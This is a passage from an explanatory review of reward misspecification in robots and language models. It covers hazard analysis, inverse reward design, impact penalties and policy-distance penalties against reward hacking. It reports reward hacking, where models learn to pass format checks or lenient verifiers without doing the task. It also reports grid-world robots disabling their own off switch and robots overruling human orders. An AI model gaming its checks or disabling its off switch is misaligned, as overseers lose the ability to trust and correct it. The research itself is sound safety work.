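Here $u^*$ is the smallest push that would have changed the known factors by the same amount, $k$ is the number of dimensions in which the person can push, and $\lambda$ is how much she minds the effort. If she pushes down with a force of 1 and sideways with a force of 0.1, the difference in brackets is 0.01. If the sideways force is 3 instead, the difference is 9 and $\hat\beta$ is 900 times lower. Most of her effort in the second case had no effect on the known factors, so she was probably correcting something else, and the robot changes its reward very little.

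Twelve people tested this on a real robot arm carrying a cup. When they corrected a factor missing from the robot's model, the robot ended up significantly closer to the behaviour they wanted than one with a fixed $\beta$ (p = 0.001). When the model included the factor, the two methods did about equally well. Participants also reported less unwanted learning, though they didn't rate the robot as significantly better at completing the task.

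Correlations between factors can hide what a reward model leaves out. When people showed the arm how to keep the cup away from their bodies, some of their movements also happened to avoid a laptop. The robot's model included the laptop but not people's bodies, so it inferred with high confidence that they cared about the laptop. Bobu and colleagues warn that this problem gets worse as the robot's set of possible rewards becomes richer, because some reward will then fit almost any single correction. Such omissions could therefore be hardest to detect when the reward model is a large neural network.

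*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) has the robot ask a person for help whenever $\hat\beta$ falls below a threshold, which suggests that a factor is missing. The person gives a few *feature traces*, in which she moves the arm from a place where the missing factor is strong to one where it is weak. To teach "distance from the laptop", for example, she starts above the laptop and moves away. Each trace puts its states in order, so a trace with 31 states, the average in the main experiment, gives 465 pairwise comparisons. A small neural network learns the factor from these comparisons, and the robot then learns how much weight to give it.

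When an expert taught the one missing factor, the learned reward was closer to the true reward than one that a neural network learned directly from demonstrations, regardless of the amount of data. Teaching a simple factor took as few as four traces. Twelve non-experts, all with a technical background, then taught factors using a mouse in a simulator. When only one factor was missing, the rewards learned with their factors were still more accurate than the neural network's, even though the network had learned from an expert's demonstrations on the real arm. When non-experts had taught every factor in the reward, it had no significant advantage over the network's. Teaching seems better suited to adding a missing factor to a nearly complete list than to building the whole list.

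Several later methods get the signal from a different source. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) measures how much each factor varies across demonstrations. If people always keep a cup level but hold it at different heights, the robot treats height as underspecified and asks about it. The paper reports that such questions recover the reward much better than random ones. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), a person corrects the robot in words, and a language model judges whether the known factors cover the correction and proposes a new factor. The system in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, 2024) finds and defines missing factors without asking anyone. This saves effort but also removes the person who might have objected to a definition.

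A push is usually ambiguous because it changes many factors at once. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) avoids this by keeping the robot's movement fixed while an object moves, so only that object can explain the correction. All of these methods still depend on behaviour that somebody has shown or corrected, so data collected in July will not cover how the van should drive on ice.

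### Starting from what could go wrong

Designers can use hazard analysis to choose factors by their consequences. In *Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), an established method, an analyst first lists the losses to prevent, such as an injured pedestrian, and the conditions that could lead to them, such as a van that can't stop in time. She then maps what each person or system controls, from the dispatcher who sets the route to the software that sets the speed. For each command, she asks what would happen if it were missing, wrong, badly timed or too short. Late braking is dangerous, so she looks for everything that could cause it, including ice, worn tyres, a dirty camera and a heavier load than the software accounts for.

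Ice is on this list even though the records contain no crashes. If a crash costs £100,000, ice costs the company roughly £10 per trip on average ($0.0002 \times 0.5 \times 100{,}000$). If one parcel in ten is late and each late parcel costs £2, lateness costs 20p per trip. A statistical criterion would find lateness far more easily because it is 500 times as common as ice, but lateness costs a fiftieth as much.

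In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied the method to advanced AI systems and found that it can identify causes of hazards that an unstructured analysis may miss. He noted that AI companies had published safety frameworks but hadn't described in detail any structured way of finding hazards. He recommended using STPA alongside capability thresholds and model evaluations, and suggested that language models could do more of the analysis. He did not show that finding more causes makes the systems safer.

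| Method | What it optimises | How safety enters | Main cost | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical criteria | Prediction with few parameters | It doesn't | Little, once the data exist | Rare events |
| Abstraction selection | Reward from planning | Only if the reward includes it | Data on every state and action | Rare states |
| Counterexample-guided refinement | A proof with little detail | Through the specification | A detailed model and computing time | Anything outside the specification |
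| Missing-factor detection | Fit to people's corrections | Through what people correct | Their time and attention | Factors that correlate with known ones |
| Hazard analysis | Coverage of the causes of harm | Directly | Expert time and long lists | Hazards nobody imagines |

Combining these methods is easier than choosing between them. Designers can use hazard analysis to list the factors that no statistical criterion may remove and to choose which tests to run deliberately. They can then use refinement to determine how finely the model needs to represent each of those factors. For the remaining factors, where a mistake would do little harm, they can rely on data. Corrections from users can reveal omissions after the van is on the road.

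### Hard limits around a learned reward

The same division of labour works inside the reward. Designers can write a few hard constraints for the worst outcomes, audit those carefully, and let a learned reward handle everything else:

$$\text{maximise } E[R_{\text{learned}}] \quad \text{while satisfying constraints } 1, \dots, m$$

The van's learned reward might cover smoothness, courtesy and dozens of other things that nobody can write down. A constraint could require that the van always be able to stop within the stretch of road it can see. If the learned reward happens to favor headlights, the van may drive with its lights on at noon, but it can't give up stopping distance to get more light. Auditors can focus on a page of constraints instead of a neural network.

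*Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (2025) describes a version for language models that trains the model to maximise a learned measure of helpfulness while keeping a safety measure below a threshold. It cites experiments in which this reduced harmful outputs more than ordinary training on human feedback, with little loss of helpfulness. But the safety measure is also learned, so its errors are as hard to inspect as those of any other reward model.

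Most of the recent evidence on written checks comes from tasks where a program can verify an answer, so it concerns correctness more than safety. It suggests that how designers combine a check with a learned score matters a great deal. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) found that adding a rule-based check to a learned score worked poorly. With a weight of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 on the check, results on verifiable tasks stayed between 55.9 and 58.7. At a weight of 0.1, the learned score can outweigh the check. A polished wrong answer with a learned score of 0.9 gets 0.81 in total, while a plain correct one with a learned score of 0.3 gets 0.37. That can't explain the poor result at 0.9, which the paper attributes to noise and unstable training. The paper's method instead anchors the learned score to the check's verdict, and it beat systems that used a language model as the verifier in all three settings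 tested.

*Beyond Monolithic Rewards* (2025) divides scoring by task instead. A rule scores answers that a program can check, and a learned model scores the rest. This is simple to audit, but the rule offers no protection when answers are open-ended, as most harmful ones are.

In *VeriGate* (2026), the learned part is a model that scores each step of a chain of reasoning. Training on that model alone raised its scores quickly but hardly changed the share of correct final answers. When the step scores counted only if the check gave no signal, for instance because every answer in a group had failed, the step scores and the share of correct answers rose together. This also eases the problem noted earlier with required criteria, that a model learns nothing when all its attempts score zero. The fix suits safety constraints less well, because it would reward some violations over others.

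Written rules can also resist reward hacking better than a learned reward over long training. *AutoRule* (2025) extracted rules from a language model's reasoning and reports that they resisted reward hacking on both familiar prompts and a separate benchmark. A baseline that corrected for answer length resisted it only on familiar prompts. The comparison is based on one training run with rules and three without.

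But a hard constraint is still a proxy. *IFDECORATOR* (2025) required answers to pass every check in a set covering format, length and style. Under strong optimisation, models learned to pass these checks without doing what the user had asked. The paper therefore added a mandatory check on whether the answer fulfils the intent of the request. This check requires judgement, so it brings back some of the uncertainty that the simpler checks were meant to avoid.

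It also matters whether a check errs by being too lenient or too strict. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained models against deliberately flawed checkers in a setting where the researchers could calculate the exact reward. One lenient checker reduced true reward in every replication, and the loss was statistically significant in most. Models exploited a second lenient checker even more. Designers who can't make a constraint exact should therefore make it too strict, as they would with a sound world model. A van that assumes ice whenever its friction readings are uncertain will be late on some dry mornings, and customers will complain. If it assumes a dry road instead, a policy rewarded for speed can increase its reward by driving where the readings are uncertain.

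## What protects against the factors that were left out anyway?

Designers can limit the harm from a missing factor without knowing what it is by keeping the system close to something people already trust, such as the situations in which the designers tested the reward, the present state of the world, or a policy that already works. These safeguards usually reduce performance somewhat, and they fail when what the system stays close to is a poor guide.

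### Treating the written reward as evidence

Engineers usually write a reward with a few situations in mind and check that it works in those. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot treat the written reward as evidence of what its designer wants in those situations, and remain uncertain about everything else.

In their example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She never thinks of lava, and her training maps contain none. The method assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that lead to good behaviour on the training maps:

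$$P(\tilde w \mid w) \propto e^{\beta\, w \cdot \tilde\phi}$$

Here $w$ is the list of true weights, $\tilde w$ is the list that Alice wrote, and $\beta$ is how good she is at writing rewards. The list $\tilde\phi$ counts how much dirt, grass and lava the robot crosses on the training maps when it follows her reward. The lava count is always zero, so the true weight on lava drops out of the formula, and the robot can learn only about dirt and grass from Alice's reward.

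Suppose each step subtracts 1 point, the direct route takes 6 steps, two of them over lava, and a detour takes 10. The robot assigns equal probability to three possible extra weights for lava.

| Weight on lava | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −26 | −10 |
| 0 | −6 | −10 |
| +10 | 14 | −10 |
| Average | −6 | −10 |
| Worst case | −26 | −10 |

A robot that takes Alice's reward literally gives lava a weight of 0 and drives through it. A robot that is uncertain about lava's weight but maximises the average reward over the possible weights does the same. The robot takes the detour only if it plans for the worst case, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues designed it to do.

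In the simulations, the robot reliably avoided lava when it had a separate indicator for each kind of terrain. It did almost as well when it saw terrain only as 50 noisy numbers and Alice had fitted her reward to samples of dirt, grass and target. But every method did much worse when a classifier first sorted each square into one of Alice's three categories, because it was likely to label some lava "target". A short list of readable categories can therefore hide the evidence that something is new.

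The method also helps with distractors. In another test, two sensors agreed on every training map but disagreed about lava, and the robot headed for a target that both sensors recognised. Likewise, if it were unclear whether customers wanted smooth driving or headlights, a van using the method would drive smoothly with its headlights on.

A robot that plans for the worst case also avoids good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that robots will need to ask the designer about such cases. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, raise the more serious objection that the method assumes the reward is completely correct in the training environment. If the van's designers forgot road wear and trained the van on weak roads, the van would treat damage to those roads as acceptable.

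The true reward must also be among those the robot considers. The original experiments allowed only weighted sums of the robot's inputs. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) allows any set of rewards, as long as the robot has starting probabilities for them and can approximately update those probabilities, but even a large set may not contain the true reward.

### When the robot's list of factors is too short or too long

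Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied how a robot with the wrong list of factors responds to orders. At each step, a person gives an order. The robot estimates her preferences from all her orders so far and does what is best by that estimate, even if she ordered something else. Since people make mistakes, a robot with the right list can do better on average than one that always obeys.

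A missing factor can make a robot overrule a sensible order. Suppose a dispatcher can send a robot van by three routes, which save 0, 5 or 10 minutes. She orders the middle one because the other two cross a weak bridge. If the van's reward can include only a weight on time saved, a positive weight makes the fastest route best and a negative weight makes the slowest best. No weight makes the middle route the single best choice, so the van concludes that she made a mistake. If the reward can also include a 20-point penalty for crossing the bridge, then at one point per minute saved the routes score −20, 5 and −10, and the middle route is best.

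The simulations followed this pattern. Robots whose models left out relevant factors obeyed less than they should have, and sometimes did worse than if they had always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant factors obeyed more than a robot with the right factors, but eventually reached the largest possible advantage over blind obedience. Milli and colleagues conclude that it is far better to include too many factors than too few.

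This seems to contradict Tien and colleagues' finding that distractors ruined learned rewards. The results probably differ because Milli and colleagues drew every factor at random and independently, so the orders eventually showed which ones didn't matter. Headlights and smoothness always occurred together, so no number of comparisons could separate their effects. Milli and colleagues' robot also chose from only ten actions at a time, so it couldn't push an irrelevant factor to an extreme, as the spinning Reacher arm did. Extra factors are therefore safest when the data vary them separately and the system can't optimise very hard.

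Milli and colleagues also found a way to detect a missing factor. If a robot infers the preferences that make a single order most probable, it should agree with that order whenever any preferences it can represent would justify it. Their robot obeys the first ten orders and checks how often it would have agreed with them. If it would often have disagreed, it is probably missing a factor, so it keeps obeying. This robot did better than the ordinary one when factors were missing, and just as well when none were.

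A longer list makes this test less sensitive. With enough factors, some combination of weights will justify almost any order, so the robot may find nothing wrong even though the bridge isn't on its list.

### Holding other factors fixed, or updating the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, whose theorems show how far an omitted factor can fall, also analysed two remedies. One is to forbid the robot to change any factor that the proxy doesn't include. Every gain in the proxy is then an equal gain in true value, provided the proxy values the included factors as the person does when the omitted factors are at their current levels.

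Holding the omitted factors fixed prevents harm but may also prevent any improvement. In one example, a recommender starts with revenue, engagement, diversity and well-being at (1, 1, 7, 7). Diversity and well-being use 98 of the 100 units in the budget. If they stay at 7, revenue and engagement can't both rise, and true value stays at 16.

The other remedy is to let the person replace the proxy or switch the robot off at regular intervals. Without further assumptions, the best she can guarantee is no gain, which she gets by switching the robot off immediately. If she leaves it on, it might destroy a lot of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue before she can react. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot is *efficient*, meaning that it lowers a factor the proxy omits only as much as it must to raise one the proxy includes.

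The person should then choose the factors with the highest sensitivity, which is the true value gained per unit of budget. In the recommender, a factor at level $s$ has a sensitivity of $1/(2s)$. This is initially 1/2 for revenue and engagement and 1/14 for the other two, so the original two-factor proxy is the right one to start with. At (5, 5, 5, 5) all four sensitivities are 1/10, and she should stop. The proof requires the robot to change the world slowly enough that she can replace the proxy before increasing it stops increasing true value.

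Combining the two remedies is certain to reach the best state, which neither guarantees alone. At each update, the person puts the most and least sensitive factors in the proxy and holds the rest fixed. In the recommender, she could start with revenue and diversity, which would move from 1 and 7 to 5 and 5, raising true value from 16 to 18. Doing the same with engagement and well-being would reach the best state and raise true value to 20.

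But at each update she has to know how much every factor matters, including those she couldn't put in the original proxy. Updating the proxy doesn't make well-being easier to measure. The robot also mustn't interfere with the updates.

Bharadhwaj (2021), in *Auditing Robot Learning for Safety and Compliance during Deployment*, describes how updating might work with real robots. Human auditors watch training in stretches and mark each one as acceptable or not. After an unacceptable stretch, they replace the proxy with another from a prepared set. The finished robot comes with a sheet listing the share of stretches the auditors accepted for each task. He acknowledges that people can't supervise training for hours or days, that a changing reward makes learning harder, and that somebody has to write reasonable replacements. The sheet could also mislead buyers, since a van that drives well for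 99 stretches and kills a pedestrian in the hundredth would score 99%.

### Penalising impact on the world

A robot can't hold unmentioned factors fixed if nobody can list them. An *impact penalty* instead discourages large changes to the world in general. At each step, the robot receives

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}),$$

where $d$ measures how far the new state is from a *baseline* state $s'$, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. Unlike an absolute ban on irreversible changes, this lets a robot break eggs for an omelette if the reward is high enough. Krakovna and colleagues showed that the choice of baseline and of distance can each create new bad incentives.

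If the penalty's baseline is the starting state, the robot has a reason to stop people from changing anything. In one grid world, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. Some penalties led the robot to take the sushi off the belt, because the customer eating it would have counted as a change.

If the baseline is what would have happened had the robot never acted, the robot may undo the good it has done. In a second grid world, the robot earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before the vase falls and breaks. Under some penalties, it collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if the robot had not acted.

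The *stepwise inaction* baseline avoids both problems by comparing the actual outcome with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing for just the last step. This works badly for a moving vehicle. On a winding road, doing nothing for a moment leads to a crash, so almost any damage looks acceptable by comparison. Krakovna and colleagues describe a car that spills its passenger's coffee without penalty.

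The simplest distance is whether the robot can still get back to the baseline, but this gives the same penalty for one broken vase as for a hundred. *Relative reachability* instead measures how many possible states the robot can no longer reach:

$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big)$$

Here $R(x; y)$ is 1 if the robot can get from state $x$ to state $y$ and 0 if it can't, though a version with discounting also counts how long it takes. Three vases, each intact or broken, give eight possible states. Breaking one vase puts four of those states out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5, while breaking all three gives a penalty of 0.875. Each further broken vase adds half as much to the penalty as the one before, so the last of a hundred would add almost nothing. Krakovna and colleagues suggest correcting this by giving some states more weight,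 but designers then have to decide which states matter.

*Attainable utility*, proposed by Alexander Turner and colleagues, uses a set of other rewards instead of a set of states. The penalty is the average change in the best score the robot could get on each reward. Krakovna and colleagues designed the sushi, vase and box-pushing worlds to test for bad incentives, and both measures avoided those incentives when combined with the stepwise baseline.

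In another world, the robot could disable its own off switch. With the "never acted" baseline, robots disabled the switch when the penalty counted only losses of reachability or attainable utility. They left it alone when the penalty counted gains as well as losses, but this penalty can also discourage improvements that people want.

The researchers chose $\beta$ by testing which value performed best when measured against the designers' true preferences, which real designers couldn't do. The exact method also compares every pair of states, so it isn't practical beyond small grids.

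An impact penalty can make up for a factor missing from the reward only if the world model includes that factor. The two-state model merged the intact vase with the broken one, so it has no separate state to lose when the vase breaks, and the penalty would be zero.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

Penalties for leaving a trusted policy have a firmer theoretical basis. Laidlaw and colleagues, who judge a proxy by its correlation with the true reward under a base policy, measure that correlation as follows. For each reward, subtract its mean under the base policy and divide by its standard deviation, which gives $\tilde z$ for the proxy and $z$ for the true reward. The proxy is *$r$-correlated* if

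$$E_{\text{base}}[\tilde z\, z] = r > 0.$$

Let $\tilde G$ and $G$ be a new policy's gains over the base policy in average proxy and true reward, measured in these standard deviations. They prove that

$$G \ge \frac{1}{r}\Big(\tilde G - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

The term $\chi^2$ measures how differently the two policies spend their time. Each combination of situation and action has a ratio, which is the new policy's share of time there divided by the base policy's share. $\chi^2$ is the average of this ratio under the new policy, minus 1.

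With $r = 0.8$, a proxy gain of 0.5 and $\chi^2 = 0.36$, true reward must rise by at least 0.175. If $\chi^2$ is 1 instead, the bound is −0.125, so the policy might be worse than the base. Marklund and colleagues had shown only that some safe amount of optimisation exists, but designers who know $r$ can use this formula to check a particular policy.

Developers usually penalise chatbots for Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model's choices. This penalty only weakly deters behaviour that was rare in the starting model. Suppose that human drivers spend one moment in 10,000 stopped on a slip road and the new policy spends one in ten there. This difference adds about 100 to the $\chi^2$ divergence but only about 0.7 to the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

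Comparing policies one action at a time can also miss how small differences add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare the situations that policies reach as well as the actions they take.

The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better. Traffic and glucose are in thousands.

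| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy with no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| Usual penalty on choices | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| $\chi^2$ penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | Not tested |

For the chatbot, comparing situations is equivalent to comparing choices, so only the measure of distance differs. The $\chi^2$ penalty prevented reward hacking in all four cases. But in the pandemic simulation, where the proxy omitted the political downside of restrictions, the improvement was only about a ninth of that from training on the true reward. Staying close to the base policy kept the omission from doing harm but didn't supply the missing information.

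These results also use the best penalty strength for each method, chosen using the true reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, point out that this is impossible in practice and that nobody has a principled way to choose $r$. Their method trains the policy against the worst reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. In the example with a proxy gain of 0.5 and $\chi^2 = 0.36$, this raises the guaranteed improvement from 0.175 to about 0.20.

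Liu and colleagues also found that Laidlaw and colleagues' policies still entered situations that the base policy never did, where neither guarantee applies. The cause was too little training of the neural network that estimates how unusual each situation is, and more training greatly reduced the problem. In the pandemic and glucose simulations, the network detected no such situations, but Liu and colleagues warn that it might have missed them.

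One version of their method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known factors. An auditor can then use the worst-case weights to see which factors a policy is most likely to sacrifice. This version did best when its list of factors was right, but it did worse when the true reward included a factor missing from the list. That omission hardly affected the version without a list.

A trusted policy may ignore the same factors that the proxy leaves out. If human drivers wear out a weak road, a van that stays close to their driving will wear it out too.

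### Checking the assumptions while the system runs

A program can also check for signs that an assumption has failed and switch the system to a more cautious mode. This is easiest with nondeterministic models, because a single observation outside the listed possibilities proves them wrong. In the van's model with a range of friction values, one second of hard braking from 20 m/s slows the van to at most 17.1 m/s. If the van is still going 18 m/s after that second, the road must be more slippery than the model allows.

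Probabilities are harder to check. Suppose the model gives each pedestrian a 2% chance of stepping out, and two of the first ten do. If the 2% estimate is right, two or more would step out about 1.6% of the time, so the result looks suspicious. But a monitor that checked 50 unrelated assumptions at that threshold would raise at least one false alarm more often than not.

The alarm may also come too late. On snow with a friction coefficient of 0.2, the van needs 102 m to stop from 20 m/s, but it keeps only 68 m clear because its model assumes more grip. After one second of emergency braking, the monitor has detected the error, but the van still needs 83 m to stop and has only 49 m left. Gentle braking earlier in the trip wouldn't have revealed the problem, because slowing by 1 m/s each second works as well on snow as on dry asphalt. The van would have to test the road by occasionally braking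 hard on an empty stretch, and slow to about 59 km/h if the test failed.

Some assumptions can fail without any warning that the van could detect. If its designers assumed that every bridge on the map could carry a loaded van, the sensor readings would be normal on each crossing until a bridge gave way. Monitoring that assumption would require sensors on the bridges themselves, and somebody would have to think of installing them.
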